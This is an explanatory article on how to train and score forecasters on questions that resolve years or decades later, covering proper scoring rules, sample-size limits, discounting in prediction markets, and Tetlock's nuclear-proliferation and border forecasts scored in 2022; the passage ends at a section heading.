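# Training and evaluating forecasters on questions that take years or decades to resolve

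## Why distant questions are hard to learn from and hard to score

Long-range forecasting means estimating how likely something is years or decades before anyone can know. A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a question precise enough to be answered yes or no later. For example, a forecaster might give 0.3 to "Will the United Nations' estimate of world population pass 10 billion by the end of 2050?" Resolution is when the answer becomes known and the forecast can be scored. The resolution lag is the time from forecast to resolution. The horizon is how far into the future the question extends. It is short if under a year, medium from one year to ten, and long beyond ten.

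Much of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from short-range questions. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the "superforecasters" (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), mostly asked about events one to six months away, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the programme set out to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolved quickly.

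### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 0.3 can't be marked right or wrong, so it is scored with a formula that combines the probability and the outcome, and the choice of formula affects what forecasters report. Suppose a tournament awards points equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for saying so, and 0.60 points for claiming certainty. Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a higher expected score than the probability the forecaster actually holds. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the honest report is the only one with the highest expected score.

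The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a two-line proof that the rule is strictly proper. Let $q$ be the true probability, $p$ the reported one and $X$ the outcome. Then the expected score is

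$$\mathbb{E}[(p-X)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster's report can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.7, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and one who exaggerates to 0.9 expects 0.25. Missing the true probability by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score on average.

The log score, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that, among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses Brier scores and Metaculus uses log scores.

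Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, measured across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 events and 35 of them occur, those forecasts are well calibrated. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. Someone who says "30% chance of rain" every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about that particular day's weather.

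Raw Brier scores can also mislead because they depend on how hard the questions are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin flips and half rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125. One who forecasts the base rate for the rare events but improves the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.20 scores about 0.124, which is slightly better. So a better score on slow-moving 20-year questions than on volatile monthly ones doesn't show that the distant future is easier to predict.

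### Learning without feedback

Forecasters learn from resolved questions, observers use them to tell good forecasters from bad, and tournaments and markets use them to determine payouts. A long wait for resolution interferes with each use in a different way, and a solution for one may not help the others. For example, a tournament could pay forecasters today for agreeing with skilled peers, but they would still have no outcome to learn from.

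Forecasters get few chances to learn from questions that take decades to resolve. If questions resolve within a month, a forecaster can go through 240 rounds of forecast, outcome and correction in 20 years. If they take 20 years, the forecaster completes one round in that time and perhaps two in a career. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats rapid accuracy feedback as a prerequisite for learning. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) makes the related point that how much experts' knowledge improves their forecasts depends on whether they can get that feedback. Experts answered that study's questions in 1988 and 1997. The 25-year forecasts became fully scorable only in 2022, and a few on nuclear war run until 2097.

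Practice on short questions can't fully replace practice on long ones, because some mistakes only appear at long horizons. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year. One treats the years as independent and correctly compounds the risk to 63% over a century. The other also gives 1% for the century, an error that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues expect from less careful forecasters. The two would get identical scores on one-year questions about nuclear war, however many they answered.

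Language models have a similar problem because developers replace them within months or a few years, so no model is likely to be in service when its own 20-year forecasts resolve. A successor could train on those forecasts and their outcomes, but it would be learning from the errors of a very different system.

### Telling good forecasters from bad

One outcome is very weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, because luck affects scores far more than skill does. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that, on a single question, the difference between two people's Brier scores has a standard deviation no larger than the typical (root-mean-square) distance between their probabilities. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points, that standard deviation can be up to 0.2, and it is close to 0.2 when the true probabilities are near 50%.

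Now suppose one of them really is better, by 0.01 Brier points per question. Over $n$ independent questions the standard error of the average difference is $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. For the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.2}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}540.$$

Even with 1,540 questions, the better forecaster passes the threshold only about half the time, because the observed gap will fall below the true one as often as above it. An 80% chance of passing takes roughly 3,140 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get numbers of the same order for a forecaster competing against a market price. They calculate that it takes 1,392 questions to detect an edge of 0.01 and 348 to detect an edge of 0.02, assuming forecasts 15 points from the market and a more lenient one-sided test.

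Detecting a bigger gap between forecasters' scores takes far fewer questions. The same paper cites results from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, on which superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. With the standard deviation still at 0.2, about 250 questions would be enough to detect this difference. But when forecasters are all fairly good, luck can decide their ranking for a long time. MacKay won a departmental tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002. A rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02, and MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck.

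A tournament that adds 30 short-term questions a month would pass 1,540 in a little over four years. An organiser could pose 1,540 questions about 2050 at once, but the calculation assumes independence, and these questions all share one history. A great-power war or a long depression would shift hundreds of the answers together. If the two forecasters' score differences correlate at only 0.01 between any two questions, the standard error of the average never falls below 0.2 × √0.01 = 0.02. That is too large to detect a true gap of 0.01, however many questions are added.

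Even benchmarks with no long wait for answers can fail to separate closely ranked models. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examines leaderboards for models that extend numerical time series, and counts each data source, rather than each test item, as one unit of evidence. On one leaderboard, Chronos Benchmark II, that analysis could not separate any of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten.

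Rare events make forecasters even harder to score, and many of the distant questions that people care most about concern rare events. If one forecaster gives 1% to each of ten catastrophes and another gives 0.1%, the first gives a 90.4% chance that none will happen and the second gives 99.0%. If none happens, the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1, although their estimates of the danger differ tenfold. Their Brier scores differ by about 0.0001 per question. If the true probability is 1%, then by the same arithmetic as before, the expected gap between their scores reaches 1.96 standard errors only after some 1,900 independent questions under the Brier score and about 1,000 under the log score.

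Earthquake forecasters can sometimes collect samples of that size because they divide a region into many small cells, whereas a forecast of human extinction can be scored on only one outcome. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests scoring rules at a true probability of 0.001 with between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, and recommends checking before any data arrive whether the expected sample could distinguish the forecasts.

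The log score's advantage over the Brier score here comes from how each treats very small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 0% loses less under the Brier score than a forecast of 3%, because it is closer in absolute terms. *The problem with the Brier score* objects to this and concludes that the rule encourages forecasters to call unlikely events impossible. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success makes up for it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend log-based rules for existential risk. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the same advice for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

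A better scoring formula doesn't create more outcomes, and it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If judges wrongly resolve 1% of questions, they will record an event with a true probability of 0.1% as a "yes" about 1.1% of the time, and a forecaster who said 1% will get a better average score than one who said 0.1%. Long lags make such errors more likely. Open Philanthropy found that some old forecasts were hard to check even though they were stated precisely, partly because an agency may have stopped measuring the quantity by the time the forecast came due.

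### Paying for an answer in 20 years

Money available now can earn interest, so at 4% a year, a dollar paid in 20 years is worth $1/1.04^{20}$, or about 46 cents, today. If a tournament docks forecasters $100 per Brier point, a forecaster who works to remove a 10-percentage-point error gains $1 in expectation. If the payment arrives in 20 years, that gain is worth 46 cents when the forecaster does the work, or 15 cents if the forecaster discounts at 10% a year.

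Concentrating the money in one large prize for the winner doesn't help. MacKay points out that a winner-takes-all reward breaks properness (the incentive to report honest probabilities), since contestants who are behind have a better chance of winning if they exaggerate. Forecasters also have to believe that someone will eventually score their forecasts. Open Philanthropy reviewed long-range forecasting exercises and found that many had no concrete plan to check their forecasts. It found no sign that the people behind even the best-known ones had ever done so.

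Discounting lowers the prices of long-term contracts in prediction markets. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. But a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere will pay at most about 46 cents for a contract that is certain to pay out in 20 years, so an observer would read a certain event as having a 46% chance.

The other side of the trade makes matters worse. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, model traders who hold to the end and earn nothing on their stakes. Let $\beta$ be what a dollar invested elsewhere would have grown to by resolution. A buyer who puts the probability at $q$ accepts a price $p$ only if $q > p\beta$, and a seller who puts it at $q'$ accepts only if $1 - q' > (1-p)\beta$. Adding the two conditions gives

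$$q - q' > \beta - 1.$$

Over 20 years at 4%, $\beta$ is 2.19, so two traders' beliefs would have to differ by 1.19 for them to trade. Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so even a trader certain of yes and a trader certain of no could not agree on a price. On these assumptions, trade at 4% stops for questions more than about 18 years away. Real traders can sell early, and some trade for fun, so the cutoff shouldn't be taken literally.

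The model predicts that prices drift towards 50% at shorter horizons, and Page and Clemen looked for this in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting exchange. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The distortion was larger when more than 100 days remained. However, the longest market ran for 649 days, and prices very near 0 and 1 were better calibrated than the model implies, so the mechanism is only a partial explanation.

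The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the stakes, and exchanges have started to do so. Kalshi began in October 2024 with 4.05% on both cash and open positions, a variable rate that stood at 3.50% in early December 2026. The brokerage Interactive Brokers advertises 3.13% on the market value of event contracts. Polymarket's *What are we doing?* describes a 4.00% reward meant to keep long-term prices accurate, but it covers only a list of markets, the most distant of which concern the 2028 US elections. Even a small shortfall in interest adds up over decades. If stakes earn 3.5% while traders could get 4% elsewhere, a $1 contract that is certain to pay out in 20 years is still worth at most about 91 cents today.

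No one can yet measure how paying interest on positions affects prices at long horizons, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated it with language models as traders. The traders put 74.9% of their wealth into the market when resolution was four days away, but only 16.9% when it was two years away. Interest raised the two-year share to 61.6% and removed about 83% of the loss in price accuracy. Without interest, that loss was a small 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen's data had suggested.

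Maresca's design is useful because the true probability is known and the traders have the same information at both horizons. But language models may trade more rationally than people do, so the size of the bias at two years is unsettled, and the bias at 20 years has only been calculated. Interest also doesn't help traders who would rather own shares, and it accrues on a position's current value, so a correct but unpopular forecast earns little while its owner waits.

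Several things might substitute for the missing outcome: old long-range forecasts that have since resolved, other people's forecasts, a forecaster's record on short-range questions, intermediate indicators, the consistency of a forecaster's answers, their later forecasts, and tests of language models trained only on old text, using past questions.

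## Long-range forecasts that have come due

Researchers can avoid the wait by scoring forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 for Open Philanthropy to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but he learned little.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet arguably fits, but when it qualified depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but it set no standard of accuracy.

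A forecaster can deal with vague wording by naming someone to decide the answer later. A Metaculus question about supposed low-energy nuclear reactors named two people to settle it, and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. This is practical for a deadline a few years away, but over 30 years the forecaster also has to predict who will still be available to judge and how they will view the question.

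Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but poorly calibrated if they were 90% sure. Few of the exercises had a baseline, a simple rule such as "the trend will continue" whose score shows how hard the questions were. Without one, a safe prediction that world population will stay above 5 billion counts as much as a risky one that came true. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely competed on the same questions, so they had little incentive to be accurate.

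Scoring old forecasts can introduce new errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study that set out to collect at least 400 long-range forecasts and treated each as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, only 3.3 percentage points higher, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also assigned an error of 13 years to a 1975 forecast about which antennas would make up the deep-space communication stations in 1985, because the stations had consisted of those antennas since 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study's results.

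The best material came from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 study of geopolitical forecasts with precise questions and numerical probabilities. Experts' accuracy declined modestly at longer horizons, though people often cite the study for the claim that it "declined toward chance five years out". Experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years and about 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. The typical gap between their probabilities and the observed frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16. Almost none of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005.

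### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

The 25-year forecasts have now resolved, and Open Philanthropy updated its review in March 2023 to point to the results. Tetlock and colleagues scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups judged whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession or a shift between neighbouring states.

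The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted outcomes that change slowly, but not so slowly that predicting no change is always right, so they set a range of 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years. They then left out countries that would have made the task trivial, such as Iceland in the nuclear questions. The nuclear list included countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly build a bomb. The other list included borders where an attentive newspaper reader could see or imagine a serious dispute.

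That produced 42 nuclear questions, 21 from each year. Five had resolved yes at 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Nine of the 40 border questions had resolved yes, a base rate of 23%.

The study compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always gives a probability of zero, predicting that nothing will change. The other gives every question the base rate for its subject and horizon, for example 12% for each nuclear question at 25 years. No one in 1988 or 1997 could have followed the base-rate rule, because it uses the frequency of events that hadn't happened yet. This makes it harder to beat than any base rate available at the time.

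Average Brier scores (lower is better) were as follows.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | "No change" rule | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
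| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not about borders. Across all three horizons, proliferation experts had an average score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. Border experts averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, a gap that chance could easily produce. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, so they were not easy for the proliferation experts to outperform.

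The proliferation experts did better than non-experts because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Both groups were well calibrated overall, but at 25 years, experts gave an average of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Forecasts above 50% were false alarms 23% of the time for experts and 45% of the time for non-experts. This is evidence against the suspicion that specialists in a danger do well only by predicting it everywhere.

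Accuracy fell on both subjects as the forecasts covered longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the Brier score rose by 0.002 for each extra year on proliferation and by 0.005 on borders. Questions get harder over longer periods because more things change, but this effect was similar on both subjects, with the base-rate rule's score worsening by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on each. Accuracy fell faster on borders because the forecasters lost more of their advantage over the rule. Their error on borders was about a third below the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth below it at 25. On proliferation, the experts' error at 25 years was still about half the rule's.

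The obvious weakness is the small sample. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts, based on their own descriptions of their work. There are also fewer independent outcomes than there appear to be. The five nuclear "yes" answers come from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), because the researchers asked about two of them in both years. Seven of the nine border changes involve Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. The significance test for the proliferation experts treats every question at every horizon as a separate observation, 126 in all, so it overstates the strength of the result.

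The answer scale was also too coarse for rare events. Forecasters could choose only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and were told to round down to zero if they felt the probability was closer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all judgments were zero. This rounding barely affects Brier scores, but it makes log scores nearly useless for rare events, since someone who believed 4% and someone who believed one in a million gave the same answer. The researchers had to replace the zeros with 0.01 before they could compute a log score. Most forecasters also finished the nuclear questions quickly, in about an hour.

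A sceptic could also object that the proliferation questions were too easy, since any newspaper reader could have dismissed Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still did better on the three countries that went nuclear. That check is weak by itself, because anyone who gives high probabilities does well on questions that all resolved yes. It is more convincing that the experts still did better when the set also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which caused real worry but didn't go nuclear.

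The researchers also rescored the forecasts against histories that nearly happened. The experts' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022. It would have shrunk but not disappeared if nuclear weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

The results for forecasts of nuclear war depend much more on a single event. In 1997, proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions, against 0.73 for non-experts. The two groups' forecasts for the century to 2097 are nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so the experts' better score so far doesn't help anyone choose between them.

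The study suggests that sceptics and optimists about long-range political forecasting should settle their disagreement by stating in advance how large an advantage they expect experts to have. A sceptic might expect an effect size of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and an optimist 0.2, give or take 0.15. The actual figure was 0.40 for proliferation, far outside the sceptic's range, and close to zero for borders, as the sceptic predicted. Building a bomb depends on engineering and on visible programmes that specialists can track, while no comparable body of knowledge exists about when borders move. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but it is a guess because the study covered only two subjects.

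Tetlock and colleagues also fit curves to the scores and extend them. They project that border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to everything shortly after 50 years, while proliferation experts still beat that strategy at 100 years. These projections deserve little weight, because each curve is fit to only three horizons and answering 50% is an easy strategy to beat. It always scores 0.25, and at 25 years even the "no change" rule does better than that on both subjects, though only narrowly on borders.

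The average of many people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's on both subjects at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, a plain average did slightly worse than a method that starts from the base rate and gives extra weight to information that only some forecasters seem to have. At 25 years the plain average did slightly better, perhaps because by then most of the disagreement between forecasters was noise.

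Language models trained only on text from before 1997 could answer the questions that experts were asked that year. This would enlarge the sample of forecasters, but it wouldn't add any outcomes.

### How risk adds up over time

Questions like these ask whether something will happen at any point before a deadline, so the probability should rise as the deadline moves further away. Suppose the chance of the event is $f$ in every period, whatever happened before. The chance that it doesn't happen in one period is $1-f$, and the chance that it doesn't happen in any of $T$ periods is $(1-f)^T$. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

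$$P = 1-(1-f)^T.$$

At a risk of 1% a year, as in the earlier nuclear war example, the chance of getting through a century without an event is $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. Some people use the yearly figure for the whole century, as in that example. Others add up the yearly risks and get 100%, which is too high.

Adding works well over short periods. Over five years, the sum is 5% and the correct answer is 4.9%, so scores on short questions won't reveal this error either.

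Tetlock and colleagues tested whether people's 10- and 25-year forecasts were closer to what they would get by compounding their five-year forecast or by adding it repeatedly. Someone who starts at 20% would reach 36% and then 67% by compounding, or 40% and then 100% by adding. Compounding fit slightly better, missing the actual forecasts by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for adding. Most people who started at 10% or higher ended up below the compounded figure, as if they had anchored on their first answer and moved too little. Proliferation experts came closest to the compounded figures.

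The coarse scale also makes this test less reliable. Someone who believed the five-year risk was 4% had to write zero. The same person, compounding correctly, would put the 25-year risk at 18% and write 0.2. Those two answers look like a violation because the formula turns a five-year risk of zero into a 25-year risk of zero.

An answer below the formula's result isn't always a mistake, either. The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the risk is 2% a year and that it is zero. The chance for next year is then 1%, and the chance for the century is half of $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 43%, whereas the formula gives 63% for a known risk of 1% a year. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the long-run probability because each year without the event is evidence that the risk is zero.

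Four of the 40 borders (10%) changed within five years. If all 40 had carried the same constant risk, compounding it would mean 41% changed by 25 years, but the actual figure was 23%. Either the risk fell after 2002 or a few disputes accounted for most of it from the start. Compounding is a good check on a single forecast, but applying it to the average of a group with differing risks overstates the total.

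Errors in the starting point and errors in compounding can also cancel out. A forecaster who starts too high and then underestimates compounding may still reach a reasonable 25-year forecast. Scoring only that forecast would reward both errors and teach the forecaster nothing about either.

### Economic forecasts over 10 and 25 years

Economics has far longer records than nuclear proliferation does. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested whether simple statistical models give accurate error ranges for the distant future. According to their 2024 working paper, they used 136 series covering ten variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. Most of the series have roughly 150 years of data.

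Each model used 48 years of data to forecast a variable's average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. For growth in GDP per person, the first forecast used data up to 1918 and covered periods starting in 1919. Each later forecast moved forward one year, until the data ran out. Every forecast included a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time, so a model is well calibrated if about 68% of its ranges do.

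For variables that tend to return to a normal level, such as growth, one of the best models was also one of the simplest, which assumes that part of this year's departure from the average carries over to next year. The middle half of its coverage rates (the share of forecast ranges that contained the actual value) ran from 61% to 80% at 10 years and from 53% to 78% at 25 years. For variables that drift, such as interest rates, the best model was a random walk, which uses the latest value as its forecast and widens the range with time. Its coverage was typically between 58% and 77% at 10 years. At 25 years its coverage varied widely between series, though Lunsford and West judge it reasonably calibrated on a broader test. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

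Well-calibrated ranges can still be too wide to be useful. Lunsford and West checked for this with a score that penalises wide ranges as well as misses, and the well-calibrated models did relatively well on it. Forecasting an average over 25 years is easier than forecasting the value in the 25th year, since high and low years partly cancel out.

The number of independent tests is smaller than the number of forecasts. The growth data yield 78 forecasts per country at 25 years, but their periods overlap almost completely. The years from 1919 to 2020 contain only four separate 25-year periods and two separate 50-year ones, and the countries went through the same depression and world war. Still, these models provide what Muehlhauser found missing from the old exercises, a simple rule with recorded past errors that anyone can compare with their own 25-year forecast of growth or interest rates.

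Professional forecasters' own error ranges do worse at much shorter horizons. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, used data from 1982 to 2022 to compare forecasters' stated uncertainty about US growth and inflation with their actual errors. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*, the forecasters were underconfident at horizons of less than a year, when their ranges were wider than necessary, and significantly overconfident at one to two years. The Liberty Street Economics post also found that, beyond a year, their stated uncertainty did not rise and fall with the size of their errors.

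These forecasters have received quarterly feedback for decades, yet their ranges for the second year ahead are too narrow. The political experts similarly moved too little from their five-year answers. In both cases people seem to underestimate how much extra time can change. The survey data stop at about two years, so it would be rash to extrapolate the size of the error to 20.

### Why horizons are hard to compare

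Forecasting websites hold far more forecasts than any of these studies, and at first sight the distant future looks easier to predict from their data. Charles Dillon, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. Forecasts that resolved within a year had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those that took more than five years averaged 0.140 (lower is better).

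This is probably because people ask different questions about different horizons. For example, on a volatile question that resolves no after a month, a forecaster might say 50% a month ahead and 40% a week ahead, for Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.16. On a stable question that resolves no after five years, the same forecaster might say 20% five years ahead and 10% one year ahead, for scores of 0.04 and 0.01. Accuracy improves on both questions as the answer gets closer. But when the four forecasts are pooled, those made at least a year ahead look more accurate, averaging 0.025 compared with 0.205 for those made within a month. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

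niplav (2022), in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, separates the comparisons that a pooled average runs together. A between-question comparison asks whether questions with longer horizons get better or worse scores. A within-question comparison asks whether forecasts on the same question improve as its resolution approaches. On PredictionBook, questions with longer horizons got slightly better scores. Within questions that had at least ten forecasts, earlier forecasts were generally worse.

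A first analysis of Metaculus forecasts, based on condensed public data, again found marginally better scores on longer questions. When niplav repeated it with 228,872 individual forecasts on 916 questions, longer questions had slightly worse scores, but both correlations were too close to zero to mean anything. Within individual questions, forecasts made further from resolution still tended to score worse, with an average correlation of 0.19 between time to resolution and Brier score.

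Another problem is that both analyses count the days from the forecast to the actual resolution. A question written in 2012 might ask whether something will happen by 2020. If it happens in 2013, the question resolves after one year and joins the short-horizon group. If it hasn't happened by 2020, the question resolves after eight years and joins the long-horizon group. Many "yes" answers therefore end up in the short-horizon group, and low probabilities score well in the long-horizon group.

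Dillon also found that events on both sites happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to grow with the horizon. Rethink Priorities suggests that people neglect base rates when a distant event sounds plausible, which may well be true. But sorting forecasts by resolution date would produce some of the same pattern even if every forecaster were perfectly calibrated. Grouping forecasts by the deadline fixed when people made them avoids this problem. Tetlock and colleagues did this by scoring every question at 5, 10 and 25 years. They found no general tendency to expect too much change. At 25 years, forecasters overestimated proliferation by 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by 3.

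Data from forecasting platforms don't yet show how far ahead people can forecast. niplav fitted curves to estimate when forecasts become about as bad as answering 50% to everything. For PredictionBook, one type of curve gave an estimate of 18 years, although the longest forecast in the data ran for only about ten, and another gave less than a day. For the full Metaculus data, the same two types of curve gave 638 days and 111 days.

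The cleanest design collects repeated forecasts on the same question as its fixed deadline approaches. The outcome and difficulty stay the same, so any change in score comes from the forecasts. But scores from the last few weeks can be misleading, because the answer is often nearly public by then. On Metaculus, the average score within a question worsens by 0.0027 Brier points for each day further from resolution. If that rate held for a year, the score would worsen by almost a full point, which is nearly the whole range from perfect to worst.

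Results from the Good Judgment Project suggest that the decline is much gentler for some people. Open Philanthropy reproduces an unpublished chart of how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. However, most of the project's questions were open for a much shorter time, so those open for 375 days were an unusual subset, and comparing accuracy at 375 and 125 days may again partly mean comparing different questions.

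Following a question about 2050 over time means recording forecasts in, say, 2026, 2030 and 2040, ideally from the same people, and keeping them all until the answer is known. A 2022 tournament on existential risk collected many more long-range forecasts than the 1988 and 1997 studies, but its most distant questions are still decades from resolution.

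## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts: the theory

A tournament organiser who can't wait until 2050 for an outcome can score each forecast today against a proxy, which is anything observable now that is used in place of the outcome. The usual proxy is other people's forecasts. Methods that score a report by comparing it with other people's reports are called peer prediction.

Paying two forecasters whenever their answers match doesn't work, because they can collect the money every time by both saying 50%, without thinking about the question. A useful method has to make honest reports earn more than uninformed agreement, and it should give better scores to better forecasters. Researchers have found several ways to do this, but each depends on an assumption about how other people's reports relate to the truth.

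### A proxy for the true probability

The most direct approach is to keep an ordinary scoring rule and replace the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) suggest this for questions such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030.

Let $q$ be the true probability, $p$ the forecaster's report and $\hat q$ the proxy. The forecaster's loss is $(p-\hat q)^2$, and its expected value is

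$$\mathbb{E}[(p-\hat q)^2] = (p-\mathbb{E}[\hat q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat q).$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best report is the proxy's average value. Reporting $q$ is therefore best exactly when the proxy is unbiased, which means that its average equals $q$ whatever $q$ is. The proxy doesn't have to be right on any single question. Suppose $q$ is 0.3 and the proxy is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. A forecaster who reports 0.3 expects a loss of 0.04, and one who reports 0.4 expects a loss of 0.05.

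The real outcome equals 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so it is an unbiased proxy, and the Brier score is a special case of this rule. But the outcome is noisy, with a variance of 0.21 at $q = 0.3$, compared with 0.04 for the proxy that is always off by 0.2. A good enough proxy could therefore separate forecasters with fewer questions than the outcomes would.

This no longer holds if the proxy is biased. If the proxy runs 10 percentage points too high, a forecaster who reports 0.4 when the true probability is 0.3 beats an honest one by 0.01 per question. Witkowski and colleagues admit that any proxy made from forecasts will be slightly biased, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. Even if forecasters therefore stay honest, the bias still affects their ranking, because someone who innocently shares the crowd's bias will outscore someone who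 doesn't.

Their own proxy starts from the mean forecast $m$ and pushes it away from 50%:

$$\hat q = \frac{m^{\alpha}}{m^{\alpha}+(1-m)^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is just the mean. With $\alpha = 2$, the value they use, a mean of 0.70 becomes 0.84.

Pushing makes sense because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private, see heads, and correctly give a 68% chance that the next flip will be heads. Someone who knew about both flips would say 76%, and an $\alpha$ of about 1.56 turns 68% into 76%. But if both had watched the same flip, 68% would already be the best forecast, and the right $\alpha$ would be 1.

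So the right proxy depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the organiser can't infer the overlap from two reports of 68%. The Good Judgment Project's researchers could choose $\alpha$ by checking which value had worked best on earlier questions, but nobody can do this yet for questions about 2060.

### A stand-in outcome with known error rates

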